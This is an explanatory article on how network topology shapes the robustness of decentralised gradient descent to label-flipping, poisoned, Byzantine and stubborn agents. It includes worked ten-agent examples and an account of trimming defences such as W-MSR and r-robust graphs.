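# How network topology affects the robustness of decentralised gradient-based learning to corrupted agents

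## Agents, graphs and corrupted participants

Decentralised learning trains one machine-learning model on data held separately by many participants, called agents, which may be phones, sensors or servers. Each agent keeps a copy of the model, improves it on its own data and exchanges copies with a few other agents, its neighbours. Over many rounds the copies converge on one shared model, and no agent has to hand over its data. The more familiar federated learning relies on a central server that collects every participant's update and sends back an average. Decentralised learning has no such server, so how quickly a change at one agent reaches the others depends on the network topology, the graph of which agents exchange models with each other.

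Without a server, there is also no central point for checking what the agents send. Some agents may hold falsified data or send false models on purpose, and their neighbours will average those models into their own. How much these corrupted agents can change the result depends on how many there are, what they send and the graph, above all the part that connects the uncorrupted agents.

### One round of training

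A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and each agent has a cost function that measures how badly a given list fits the agent's data. The gradient of the cost is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, so a small step against the gradient lowers it. Decentralised gradient descent combines such steps with averaging. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, break each round into three steps:

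1. Local step. Every agent computes the gradient of its own cost at its current model and moves the model a short distance (the step size) against it.
2. Exchange. The agent sends the updated model to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. Aggregation. The agent merges the received models with its own, and enters the next round with the result.

Agents with a lot of data usually estimate the gradient from a small random sample, which adds noise. The method is then called decentralised stochastic gradient descent, or decentralised SGD.

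A regular agent follows this protocol on clean data. Every other agent is corrupted. The goal is a model x that minimises the average cost of the regular agents only:

f(x) = (1/R) Σ f_w(x), with the sum over the R regular agents w.

No agent can compute this function, because no regular agent knows which of the others are regular. A method can fail by including a corrupted agent's model in the average or by excluding a regular agent whose data are unusual. Several of the robust methods in later sections fail in the second way.

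### Mixing weights

The simplest aggregation is a weighted mean. The mixing matrix W lists the weights: the entry W_ij is the weight that agent i gives to the model of agent j, and it is zero when the two have no link. With step size η and gradient g_j at agent j, one full round reads

new x_i = Σ_j W_ij (x_j − η g_j).

Every row of W sums to one, so each new model is a weighted average. If every column also sums to one, W is doubly stochastic, and all agents have equal influence on the model that the network converges to. On a ring, W is doubly stochastic if each agent gives a weight of 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours, as in *An Improved Analysis of Gradient Tracking for Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022).

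When agents have different numbers of neighbours, the obvious weighting, an equal average over each agent and its neighbours, is not doubly stochastic. Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* that under this weighting an agent's influence is proportional to its number of neighbours plus one. In one of their 30-agent graphs, a hub has 13.4 per cent of the total influence and a sparsely linked agent has 2.1 per cent, compared with an equal share of 3.3 per cent.

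Metropolis-Hastings weights remove the imbalance. Two neighbours with d_i and d_j links give each other the weight 1/(1 + max(d_i, d_j)), and each agent gives its own model the remaining weight. Since both ends of a link use the same weight, the columns of W sum to one whenever the rows do. To compute these weights, neighbours only have to tell each other how many links they have (Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat, 2017, *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization*).

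### How averaging brings agents to agreement

Without gradient steps, each agent only averages its number with its neighbours' numbers. In a ring of 10 agents with weights of 1/3, one agent starts with 10 and the rest with 0. After one round, that agent and its two neighbours hold 3.33 each. After two rounds, five agents hold 1.11, 2.22, 3.33, 2.22 and 1.11. The total is still 10, and in the long run every agent's number approaches 1, the initial average.

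Nedić and colleagues give the general argument for why the agents' values converge. If a path joins every pair of agents, then after enough rounds each agent's value is a weighted average of all the starting values, with every weight at least some positive β. The gap between the highest and lowest values is then at most 1 − 2β times its original size, and the same bound applies again over the next stretch of rounds. Doubly stochastic weights keep the total unchanged, so the agents converge to the initial average. Each agent must also keep some weight on its own value, because otherwise two agents could swap values forever.

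The eigenvalues of W determine how fast the agents approach agreement. For symmetric weights, any disagreement among the agents is a sum of fixed patterns, the eigenvectors, and each round of averaging multiplies each pattern by its eigenvalue. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to all agents holding the same number. The next-largest in absolute value, written ρ here, corresponds to the disagreement that shrinks most slowly, and the spectral gap is 1 − ρ. On the ring of 10, ρ is 0.873 and the gap is 0.127, so the slowest pattern takes about 17 rounds to shrink tenfold.

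A second measure depends only on the links, not on their weights. It comes from the Laplacian matrix L = D − A, where the diagonal matrix D holds each agent's number of links and the adjacency matrix A has a 1 for every link and a 0 elsewhere. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero. The second-smallest, mu2, is the algebraic connectivity, which Miroslav Fiedler established as a measure in 1973. It equals the smallest possible sum of squared differences across all links when the agents hold numbers that sum to zero and whose squares sum to one. A low value means that the graph has a bottleneck, so the agents can hold quite different values while few links join unequal ones. The value is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected.

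When every link has the same weight w, W = I − wL, where I is the identity matrix, so each Laplacian eigenvalue mu gives an eigenvalue 1 − w·mu of W. This is how the ring's mu2 of 0.38 gives its ρ of 0.873. But mu2 and the spectral gap can rank graphs differently. A star of 10 agents, with one centre and nine outer agents, has a mu2 of 1, well above the ring's, but its spectral gap under Metropolis-Hastings weights is only 0.10, below the ring's 0.127. The gap is small because the centre has nine links, which reduces the weight on every link to 1/10 and leaves each outer agent with a weight of 9/10 on its own value.

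The number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy can also depend on the number of agents, n. Nedić and colleagues bound it by a constant multiple of n² for agents in a line. For expander graphs, which have few links and no bottlenecks, their bound does not grow with n.

### What topology does when nobody is corrupted

In training, the gradient steps create new disagreement in every round while averaging removes the old. The consensus error, which measures how far the regular agents' models are from one another, settles where the two balance. Suppose that in each round the agents' gradients differ from their mean by at most G. One round then adds at most ηG of disagreement, and averaging cuts this to ρηG, then ρ²ηG, and so on. Adding up the leftovers of all past rounds gives a ceiling of

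ηG · ρ/(1 − ρ),

which is the bound that Palmieri and colleagues derive. On a complete graph, in which every agent has a link to every other, ρ is zero and the agents agree exactly after each averaging step. On the ring of 10 the factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is 6.9. The bound is conditional, though, because G is an assumption: agents whose models have drifted apart will also compute different gradients, even on the same data.

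Gradients differ for two main reasons, and the graph treats them differently. One is heterogeneity, the difference between the agents' gradients that comes from the difference between their data. Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026), in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD*, measure it by ζ², a cap on the average squared distance between an agent's gradient and the joint gradient. (Peng and colleagues use the largest distance instead of the average.) The other is sampling noise, with variance σ². For small enough steps, Takezawa and colleagues bound the mean squared distance of the models from their average by

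η² · [24 ζ² (1 − p)/p² + 3 σ² S].

Here p is 1 − ρ², which they call the spectral gap. When the gap as defined above is small, p is roughly double it. S is the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over all eigenvalues λ of W except the leading one, divided by the number of agents.

Noise is independent across agents, so it spreads over all the patterns of disagreement, and averaging removes most of those quickly. Heterogeneity persists from round to round, and in the worst case all of it lies in the pattern that averaging removes most slowly, as when the agents on one side of a ring hold the digits 0 to 4 and those on the other side hold 5 to 9. As a ring grows, S rises in proportion to the number of agents n, while the heterogeneity factor (1 − p)/p² rises roughly as n⁴.

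This largely explains why rings and complete graphs trained almost alike in experiments, although theory had predicted that the number of rounds would grow in inverse proportion to the spectral gap. Neglia, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized gradient methods*, attributed the mismatch to the older bounds, which used the size of the gradients where only their variation between agents matters. Splitting one dataset randomly among the agents keeps that variation small. Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi (2023), in *Beyond spectral gap (extended)*, showed that training on identically distributed data gets faster as a ring grows, up to a limit that depends on the problem, even though the ring's spectral gap goes to zero.

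Newer experiments support this. Palmieri and colleagues trained 30 agents on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, over five graphs that ranged from a ring to a complete graph. When every agent had the same mix of digits, the learning curves nearly coincided, though each came from a single graph and a single split of the data. Takezawa and colleagues gave 200 agents the same data and changed the other eigenvalues while holding p fixed. The final loss rose with S, so the spectral gap alone does not predict performance even when all agents have the same data.

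Topology matters for convergence when agents hold different data. *Removing Data Heterogeneity Influence Enhances Network Topology Dependence of Decentralized SGD* (Yuan, Alghunaim and Huang, 2022) shows that the heterogeneity term in the convergence rate depends more strongly on connectivity than any other term. Yuan and colleagues also note that plain decentralised gradient descent ends up slightly off the true minimum when data differ, even with exact gradients and no attacker. However, Vogels and colleagues argue that the standard guarantees are loose when each agent has varied data nearby, because they cover the worst case, in which the most distant agents have the most different data.

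### The regular subgraph

Suppose some agents are corrupted and the regular agents have a perfect defence that ignores everything the corrupted agents send. The regular agents then average over the regular subgraph, which is what remains after deleting the corrupted agents and their links. Its connectivity can be much worse than that of the whole network. The table gives mu2 with a weight of 1 on every link, and the spectral gap under Metropolis-Hastings weights.

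| Whole graph | mu2 | Spectral gap | Agent removed | What remains | mu2 | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 10 | 0.38 | 0.13 | any | line of 9 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Star of 10 | 1 | 0.10 | the centre | 9 isolated agents | 0 | 0 |
| Star of 10 | 1 | 0.10 | an outer agent | star of 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Complete graph of 10 | 10 | 1 | any | complete graph of 9 | 9 | 1 |

On the ring, removing one agent cuts mu2 to less than a third of its value, and the slowest-decaying disagreement takes about 56 rounds to shrink tenfold, up from 17. In the bound of Takezawa and colleagues, the removal raises the noise factor S from about 0.75 to 1.7 and the heterogeneity factor from about 13 to 148. Losing one agent would therefore have little effect on a network whose agents have similar data, but could do serious harm if their data are very different.

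The star is the extreme case, because all its connections run through one agent. It has a higher mu2 than the ring, but without that agent the other nine cannot exchange anything. Takezawa and colleagues prove that even a disconnected network reaches the optimum, at the pace of an agent training alone, if the agents' costs are identical and convex (bowl-shaped, without separate valleys). The proof does not apply to neural networks, whose costs are not convex. With non-convex costs, isolated agents can settle in different valleys, and the average of their models may lie in none of them. If the nine agents hold different data, each fits only its own data.

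### What corrupted agents can do

The mildest corruption in the later cases is label flipping, in which an agent follows the protocol exactly but trains on wrongly labelled examples. In Peng and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a poisoned agent changes each label b to 9 − b, so a picture of a 3 is labelled 6. In practice, a social network user might mark harmful posts as safe to mislead a shared moderation model.

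False labels can do only limited harm per round. Softmax regression is a basic classifier that turns weighted sums of the inputs into probabilities. Its gradient for one example is the input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. A wrong label changes that difference but cannot make it large. Peng and colleagues therefore assume that the distance between a poisoned agent's gradient and the regular agents' joint gradient is at most A.

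Arbitrary data poisoning removes the cap. The agent still computes gradients and averages as it should, but it may invent the inputs as well as the labels, and extremely large inputs produce extremely large gradients. A Byzantine agent need not follow the protocol. It can send any model without training, and can send different models to different neighbours in the same round. Since a Byzantine agent could also behave like a poisoned one, a guarantee against Byzantine agents covers poisoned agents too, but not the reverse. Much of the apparent disagreement among published results arises because papers assume different attackers.

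The usual defence is to replace the weighted mean with a robust aggregator, a rule that discards, clips or down-weights received models that look extreme. Its output should stay close to some average of the regular models in the neighbourhood, whatever the corrupted neighbours send. Each agent has to apply the rule to its own neighbourhood, where the fraction of corrupted agents (the local contamination rate) can be far higher than in the whole network (the global contamination rate). On the ring of 10, for example, a single corrupted agent gives a global rate of 1/10 but a local rate of 1/3 for each agent beside it.

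Judging a defence requires measuring both consensus error, which is how much the regular agents' models differ, and learning error, which is how poorly their average model solves their joint problem. Researchers usually measure learning error by the squared size of the gradient of f at the average model, which is zero at a solution. Both measurements are needed because regular agents that all held the same useless model would have a consensus error of zero. Peng and colleagues found a milder case of this on a ten-agent graph with one label-flipping agent. Every aggregation rule they tried reduced the consensus error to the order of 10⁻⁵, whether or not the agents' data were alike, but most of the rules lost accuracy when no two agents had a class of images in common.

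## One corrupted agent in a network that averages

Suppose ten agents train a model with a single parameter x. Nine of them are regular and have the cost x²/2, which is lowest at 0. The tenth is corrupted, and its cost, (x − 10)²/2, is lowest at 10. The regular agents' joint solution is 0, so any distance from 0 is damage. All ten agents use the weighted mean. The gradient at agent j is x_j − b_j, where b_j is that agent's own minimum (0 or 10), so one round of training reads

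new x_i = Σ_j W_ij [(1 − η) x_j + η b_j].

The bracketed term is the local step, which moves each agent's model a fraction η of the way towards the minimum of that agent's cost. The regular agents all have the same cost, so the whole error comes from the corrupted agent.

### A corrupted agent that follows the protocol

In the mildest case the corrupted agent computes its gradients and averages as it should, but on a false cost. Add up the ten new models. If W is doubly stochastic, each column sums to one, so each agent's bracket enters the total exactly once, however the graph splits it among the neighbours. The ten minima average 10/10 = 1, and therefore

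new average = (1 − η) · old average + η · 1.

The average settles at 1 on every connected graph, and its speed doesn't depend on the graph. With η = 0.1, the distance from 1 shrinks tenfold in about 22 rounds on a ring, a star or a complete graph. *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same cancellation to show that under doubly stochastic weights only the agents' gradients can move the plain average.

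The figure of exactly 1 depends on all the costs having the same curvature. If the corrupted agent's cost had nine times the curvature of the others, the minimum of the joint cost would move from 1 to 5. With a fixed step size, the average would also miss that minimum by an amount that depends on the graph, because the sum of the gradients would no longer depend only on the average.

The graph does change how far individual agents settle from the average, because slower mixing leaves more of the error with the corrupted agent. With η = 0.1 and Metropolis-Hastings weights, all ten agents settle at exactly 1 on the complete graph. On the ring, the corrupted agent settles at 1.99, its neighbours at 1.77 and the agent opposite at 0.36. The spread is wider on a star with a corrupted outer agent, where that agent settles at 5.21, the centre at 1 and the other outer agents at 0.47.

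This protection weakens as the step size shrinks. At η = 0.01 the ring's values lie between 0.89 and 1.15, and the star's regular outer agents have risen to 0.91. *Exact Diffusion for Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2017) gives the general rule for a closely related method: with a constant step size, the squared error is of the order of the squared step size. If the steps shrink over time at a suitable rate, every agent reaches the minimum of the joint cost, which here is at 1.

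In *Security of Distributed Gradient Descent Against Byzantine Agents*, Anand and Bastianello (2025) appear to reach a different conclusion about topology. They also compared a ring, a star and a complete graph of ten agents with quadratic costs and doubly stochastic weights. One Byzantine agent adds a disturbance of limited size to its model and tries to stay below the alarm threshold of a monitor at another agent. For 100 random sets of costs, they computed upper and lower bounds on how high the attacker could push the network's total cost over 30 rounds. The star was the most vulnerable. The complete graph had the smallest lower bound, but its upper bound was nearly the same as the ring's.

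That total includes the corrupted agent's own share, which may explain much of the ranking. In the example above with η = 0.1, the squared distances from 0 sum to 10 on the complete graph, 13.5 on the ring and 29.9 on the star with a corrupted outer agent, which gives the same ranking. Without the corrupted agent's share, the sums are 9.0, 9.6 and 2.8, so the star ranks best. Anand and Bastianello also prove that the possible damage is unbounded if the disturbance is unbounded and the monitor and attacker are at different agents.

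### Equal weights give unequal influence

Now let each agent take an equal average over its neighbourhood, itself included. W is then only row-stochastic: its rows sum to one, but its columns need not. The plain average no longer follows a simple rule. A weighted average does, if its weights π_i satisfy

Σ_i π_i W_ij = π_j for every agent j.

These weights are the agents' long-run influence. Palmieri and colleagues proved that they are proportional to d_i + 1 here, where d_i is agent i's number of neighbours. If agents i and j are linked, i gives j the weight 1/(d_i + 1), and multiplying this by d_i + 1 gives 1. Multiplying j's weight on i by d_j + 1 also gives 1, so influence is equal in both directions across every link.

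In a star of ten agents, the centre averages ten models and each outer agent averages two, for a total of 10 + 9 · 2 = 28. The centre has an influence of 10/28, or 36 per cent, and each outer agent has 2/28, or 7 per cent. The π-weighted average of the models settles at 10 times the corrupted agent's influence, which is 3.57 if the centre is corrupted and 0.71 if an outer agent is. On the ring and the complete graph, every agent has the same number of neighbours and so an influence of 1/10, and the average settles at 1.

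*On the Distributed Optimization over Directed Networks* (2015) shows that agents using row-stochastic weights still agree with one another, but on the minimum of a different cost, in which each agent is weighted in proportion to its entry in π.

The exact shares depend on how much weight agents give to themselves. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ghaderi and Srikant, 2012) studies agents that average their neighbours' values and give a fixed share ε to their own. An agent's influence is then proportional to its degree d_i, whatever the value of ε. The centre of the star would have 9/18, or half, of all influence, and with a false minimum at 10 it would pull the network to 5.

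Liu and colleagues deliberately give some agents, such as those with more data, more influence on the result, and they construct weights that produce any chosen set of influences. Palmieri and colleagues note that, with clean data, information held at a hub has a larger effect on the shared model, while information at the edge of the network becomes diluted. False data held at a hub also has a larger effect.

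Metropolis-Hastings weights would equalise the influence, but they rely on agents reporting their number of links truthfully. The corrupted centre of the star could claim to have one link instead of nine, and each outer agent would then give it a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/10. If the centre still averages all ten models equally, its influence is back at 36 per cent. If it gives each outer agent a smaller weight w and keeps the rest for itself, its influence is 1/(1 + 18w), which approaches 100 per cent as w goes to zero.

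### A stubborn agent

At w = 0, the corrupted agent is a stubborn agent, which ignores whatever it receives and sends the same value in every round. In this example, that value is 10, the regular agents start at 0, and we leave out the gradient steps for now.

The ring of ten in the previous section had the same starting values, but there the agent at 10 averaged along with the others, and every agent approached 1. Here that agent stays at 10, and its two neighbours hold 3.33 after one round and 4.44 after two, and their values keep rising. The sum of all the agents' values is no longer constant, because the stubborn agent raises its neighbours' values without lowering its own.

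An agent's gap is its distance from 10. The stubborn agent's gap is always zero, and a regular agent's new gap is a weighted average of the gaps in its neighbourhood. By the argument that Nedić and colleagues use for ordinary averaging, after enough rounds every regular agent's gap is an average that gives the stubborn agent's zero gap some positive weight, so the largest gap keeps shrinking by at least that share. On any connected graph, every regular agent therefore converges to 10, even if it gives the stubborn agent no direct weight and the stubborn agent has only a tiny influence on it through others.

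Ghaderi and Srikant prove this for their opinion model. They also prove a version for several stubborn agents with different values, in which each regular agent settles at a weighted average of the stubborn agents' values. The weight on a stubborn agent's value is the probability that a random walk on the graph, starting from the regular agent, reaches that stubborn agent before any other stubborn agent. The regular agents' starting values do not affect the outcome.

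The graph does affect how long the takeover lasts. Pirani and Sundaram (2014), in *On the Smallest Eigenvalue of Grounded Laplacian Matrices*, study the eigenvalue that sets the pace, which comes from the Laplacian after deleting the stubborn agent's row and column. It is at most

d_s / (n − 1),

the stubborn agent's number of links divided by the number of regular agents. A stubborn agent in the complete graph or at the centre of a star attains this limit, which is 9/9 = 1. On the ring the limit is 0.22 and the actual value only 0.10, because the value 10 has to travel around the ring one agent at a time.

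Bottlenecks can widen that difference. Pirani and Sundaram give the example of two complete graphs of n/2 agents each, joined by a single link, with the stubborn agent in one of them. The stubborn agent's number of links would alone allow an eigenvalue of about 1/2, but the single link between the graphs limits it to at most 2/n. They also show that the eigenvalue stays of the order of d_s/(n − 1) if the algebraic connectivity of the regular subgraph is high enough relative to the stubborn agent's number of links. So under plain averaging, good connections among the regular agents help the false value spread.

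In a complete graph, ordinary averaging reaches agreement in one round, but a single fully stubborn agent takes much longer to pull the others to its value. Ghaderi and Srikant find that this time grows in proportion to the number of agents, n, because each regular agent gives the stubborn value only about 1/n of its total weight.

### How gradient steps resist

Pure averaging gives the regular agents no reason to return to 0, but training does. On the complete graph, all regular agents hold the same value x after each averaging step. In the next round they first shrink it to (1 − η)x, and then average nine such values with one 10. The value stops changing when

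x = 0.9 (1 − η) x + 0.1 · 10, so x = 1/(0.1 + 0.9η).

This is 5.26 with η = 0.1, 9.17 with η = 0.01 and 9.91 with η = 0.001. The table gives the same calculation for the other graphs under Metropolis-Hastings weights. The first column of numbers is for pure averaging, and the other three give the average value that the nine regular agents settle at.

| Graph and position of the corrupted agent | Stubborn, no gradient steps: rounds to shrink the gap tenfold | Follows protocol, η = 0.1 | Stubborn, η = 0.1 | Stubborn, η = 0.01 |
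|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph, any | 22 | 1.00 | 5.26 | 9.17 |
| Ring, any | 69 | 0.89 | 3.19 | 7.95 |
| Star, centre | 22 | 1.00 | 5.26 | 9.17 |
| Star, outer agent | 227 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 5.06 |

With a stubborn agent and a fixed step size, the choice of graph makes a large difference, and the complete graph is among the worst. Agents on the same graph can also settle at very different values, which an average over them does not show. On the ring with η = 0.1, the stubborn agent's neighbours settle at 6.33 and the agent opposite it settles at 1.28.

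Ghaderi and Srikant describe this kind of balance as an electrical circuit, in which each agent's value is a voltage. The stubborn agent is a 10-volt battery and the links are wires. Each regular agent's pull towards its own minimum acts as a wire from that agent to the ground, at 0 volts. Voltage falls with distance from the battery because some current drains away at every agent. A smaller step size makes the wires to the ground thinner, so every agent's voltage rises towards 10. The circuit matches decentralised gradient descent exactly when all links have equal weight and agents subtract the gradient after averaging instead of before.

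### Shrinking steps and the price of exactness

Shrinking the steps therefore has opposite effects in the two attacks. When every agent follows the protocol, it removes the remaining disagreement and brings them all to the exact minimum of the joint cost. With a stubborn agent, it removes the only thing that keeps the regular agents from converging to that agent's value.

Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) prove in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* that one agent that keeps its value fixed can make all regular agents converge to that value, whatever their own costs. This happens if paths lead from that agent to every other agent and the step sizes go to zero. The theorem covers one-parameter models whose costs are convex and have bounded gradients. Quadratic costs generally have unbounded gradients, but in the ten-agent example the values stay between 0 and 10, so the regular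 agents' gradients never exceed 10.

The proof combines the two ideas above. A stubborn agent's row in W has a 1 for itself and zeros elsewhere, so that agent has all the long-run influence. A gradient step can move a regular agent away from the stubborn agent's fixed value by at most the step size times the largest gradient, while averaging keeps removing a share of the accumulated distance. The distance therefore shrinks to zero as the step size does. This result holds only in the long run. On the star with a stubborn outer agent, the regular agents' balance point is still only about halfway to 10 when the step size has fallen to 0.01.

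Sundaram and Gharesifard point out that an agent that never changes its value may be easy to detect, so their next theorem considers an attacker that nobody can detect. Suppose an algorithm always finds the exact joint minimum when all agents are regular, for any convex costs with bounded gradients. A single adversary can then make the algorithm converge to any value the adversary chooses.

The adversary only has to follow the protocol with a well-chosen false cost. To move the ten agents to 5, it must cancel the nine regular agents' gradients at that point, which sum to 45. The cost (x − 50)²/2 has gradient −45 there, so the adversary behaves as if its minimum were at 50. Capping the gradient far from 5 keeps this cost within the theorem's conditions. The other agents cannot rule out that the adversary is an ordinary agent with unusual data. An algorithm that finds the exact minimum when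 every agent is honest must therefore return 5, because 5 would be the right answer if the cost were genuine. Adding links would not help, because the argument holds even if every agent can see what all the others send.

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the consequence as an unavoidable loss of optimality in resilient methods. But the theorem depends largely on allowing arbitrary costs. If the agents know that regular gradients can differ only by a certain amount, an adversary that wants to pass as regular can shift the answer only by a limited amount. *Decentralized Learning Robust to Data Poisoning Attacks* (Mao, Data and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that finds the optimal model without attacks and reaches approximate consensus when an adversary changes some agents' costs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because agents can nearly agree with one another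 and still be far from the regular agents' solution.

### When the graph matters

Some Byzantine attacks leave the average as independent of the graph as false data do, so the distinction between poisoned and Byzantine agents does not determine whether the graph affects the average. Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning*, note that one malicious agent can drive plain averaging to an arbitrarily poor model. In their experiments with 32 agents on a complete graph, malicious agents add a constant δ, as large as 10,000, to every parameter after each local step.

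In the ten-agent example, an agent that adds δ in every round has the same effect as one whose minimum lies δ/η further away. With η = 0.1, an agent whose true minimum is at 0 and that adds 1 per round has the same effect as one with a false minimum at 10. Under doubly stochastic weights, the network average again settles at 1 on every connected graph. A larger δ does more damage, but the average still does not depend on the graph.

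Topology matters when the corrupted agent stops averaging. As long as the agent averages its neighbours' models with the prescribed doubly stochastic weights, its false contribution enters the total once per round, and the graph only determines where the damage collects. Peng and colleagues also find that their error bounds for the weighted mean under flipped labels do not depend on topology. Once the agent stops averaging, the graph determines how quickly the others approach its value and, at a fixed step size, how close they come.

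Row-stochastic weights are the exception, because they make an agent's position matter even when it follows the protocol. Even doubly stochastic weights equalise influence only in the long run. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) argues that, over a limited number of rounds, a corrupted agent's position still affects how much of its influence reaches the regular agents.

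## Two groups with one link per agent: discarding extreme values

Under plain averaging, one stubborn agent can pull every regular agent to its own value. One defence, dating from the 1980s, discards the most extreme values before averaging. It works well when every agent receives values from every other agent, but on sparser graphs it can cut regular agents off from one another. Neither the number of links nor the usual measures of connectivity predict when this happens.

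The example in this section has ten agents in two groups of five. Each agent is linked to the four others in its group and to one partner in the other group. The graph is well connected by the usual measures. If it loses any four agents, the rest can still reach one another, and mu2 is 2, compared with 0.38 for the ring of ten. If each agent gives a weight of 1/6 to itself and to each neighbour, plain averaging removes a third of the difference between the groups in every round. Larger versions are even harder to disconnect. With 100 agents, an attacker would have to remove 50.

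### How trimming works

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a trimming rule called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. Each regular agent assumes that at most F of its neighbours are corrupted, but does not know which. In every round it does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F largest of the values that are strictly above its own. If there are F or fewer, it discards them all.
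3. It does the same with the F smallest of the values strictly below its own.
4. It averages its own value with whatever is left.

An agent never discards its own value. Earlier versions of the rule always removed the F largest and F smallest values, so an agent could throw away the only value it knew to be correct.

Trimming keeps the regular agents within their original range on any graph. Suppose all their values lie between 0 and 1 and a corrupted neighbour sends 10. Only corrupted agents can send values above 1, and an agent has at most F corrupted neighbours, so any values above 1 are among the F largest, which the agent discards. In the previous section, a stubborn agent at 10 on the complete graph of ten agents held the regular agents at 5.26 with a step size of 0.1. With F = 1, each regular agent discards the 10 and they all stay at 0.

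The drawback is that an agent cannot tell a false extreme value from a true one. It may discard up to 2F values per round, and all of them may come from regular agents.

### A stalemate without an attacker

Suppose the agents in the first group hold 0 and those in the second hold 1, with F = 1 and no agents corrupted. An agent at 0 receives four 0s from its own group and a single 1 from its partner. The 1 is the only value above its own, so the agent discards it, averages five 0s and stays at 0. An agent at 1 discards its partner's 0 in the same way and stays at 1. The next round starts from the same values, so the groups never agree.

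This also happens when values within a group differ, provided every value in one group is below every value in the other. Each agent's partner in the other group then holds the most extreme value the agent receives, so the agent discards the only value it gets from that group.

Training makes the problem worse. Suppose each agent in the first group has the loss x²/2, minimised at 0, and each agent in the second has (x − 1)²/2, minimised at 1. All ten agents start at 0.5, which minimises their combined loss. With a step size of 0.1, the first local step moves one group to 0.45 and the other to 0.55. Every agent now discards its partner's value, and the groups drift apart until one reaches 0 and the other 1. Under plain averaging, the groups would settle at 0.42 and 0.58, or both at 0.5 if the step size shrank over time.

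The stalemate does little harm if both groups have similar data, because they end up with similar models anyway. If one group has only the digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9, neither learns the other's digits.

Extra links between the groups do not help if F rises with them. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with two groups of four in which each agent has two links to the other group. Disconnecting this graph requires removing five of its eight agents, but with F = 2 every agent discards both outside values and the same stalemate occurs.

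### r-robust graphs

Each agent discards values on its own, so trimming depends on how many neighbours a single agent has outside its group. Ordinary connectivity instead measures how many links or agents join two groups in total. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty sets of agents with no member in common, at least one of the sets contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own set. The two sets need not cover the whole graph.

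In the two-group graph, every agent has exactly one neighbour outside its group, so taking the groups as the two sets shows that the graph is not 2-robust. It is 1-robust, as every connected graph is. An r-robust graph stays connected after the loss of any r − 1 agents, and each of its agents has at least r neighbours. The converse is false. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, use the two-group graph to show that a graph can stay connected after losing almost half its agents and still be only 1-robust.

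| Graph of ten agents | Links | Fewest agents whose loss disconnects it | Largest r for which it is r-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Two groups of five, one link per agent | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Complete graph of five, then five agents added with three links each | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| Complete graph | 45 | none | 5 |

Of the two graphs with 25 links, the one that scores higher on one measure scores lower on the other. No graph of n agents can be more than ⌈n/2⌉-robust, so even the complete graph of ten agents reaches only 5.

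### When trimming leads to agreement

LeBlanc and colleagues distinguish malicious agents from Byzantine ones. Both can choose any value, but a malicious agent must send the same value to all its neighbours, as happens when agents broadcast by radio. They also consider two limits on corruption, a total limit of at most F corrupted agents in the whole network and a local limit of at most F in the neighbourhood of any regular agent. The table lists their conditions for the regular agents to agree on a value within the range of their starting values, whatever those values are.

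| Corrupted agents | Limit | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Total | The whole graph is (F+1, F+1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
| Malicious | Local | The whole graph is (2F+1)-robust | Sufficient |
| Malicious | Local | The whole graph is (F+1)-robust | Necessary |
| Byzantine | Total or local | The regular subgraph is (F+1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient |

The first row needs a stricter property. In each pair of sets, an r-robust graph only has to contain one agent with r neighbours outside its own set, and the attacker may corrupt that agent. A graph is (r, s)-robust if, for any two such sets, either every agent in one of them has r neighbours outside its set, or at least s agents across the two sets do. When r and s are both F + 1, F malicious agents cannot occupy all of these well-connected positions.

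The proof shows why the condition requires F + 1 neighbours. Suppose the highest and lowest regular values levelled off at different limits. Take the agents near the top as one set and those near the bottom as the other. Some regular agent, say in the top set, has at least F + 1 neighbours outside its set, all with lower values. It discards at most F of these values, so at least one enters its average and lowers it by at least a fixed fraction of the distance. Within as many rounds as there are regular agents, one of the sets loses all its regular members. The highest or lowest regular value has then moved past its supposed limit, which is a contradiction.

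Under a local limit, a large network may contain many corrupted agents in total. The regular agent needs 2F + 1 outside neighbours because up to F of them may be corrupted and it may discard F of the remaining F + 1, leaving one whose value it keeps.

The conditions for malicious agents under a local limit leave a gap between F + 1 and 2F + 1. LeBlanc and colleagues show that 2F-robustness is not enough in general. For F = 1, their counterexample also has ten agents. Eight of them form the body of a 2-robust graph. The ninth only receives values, from two agents in one corner of the body, and the tenth does the same in another corner. One agent in each corner is malicious. The ninth agent starts at the lowest value in the network, and its malicious neighbour always sends that value. Its other neighbour sends a higher value, which the ninth agent discards, so it never changes its own value.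 The tenth agent is stuck at the highest value in the same way.

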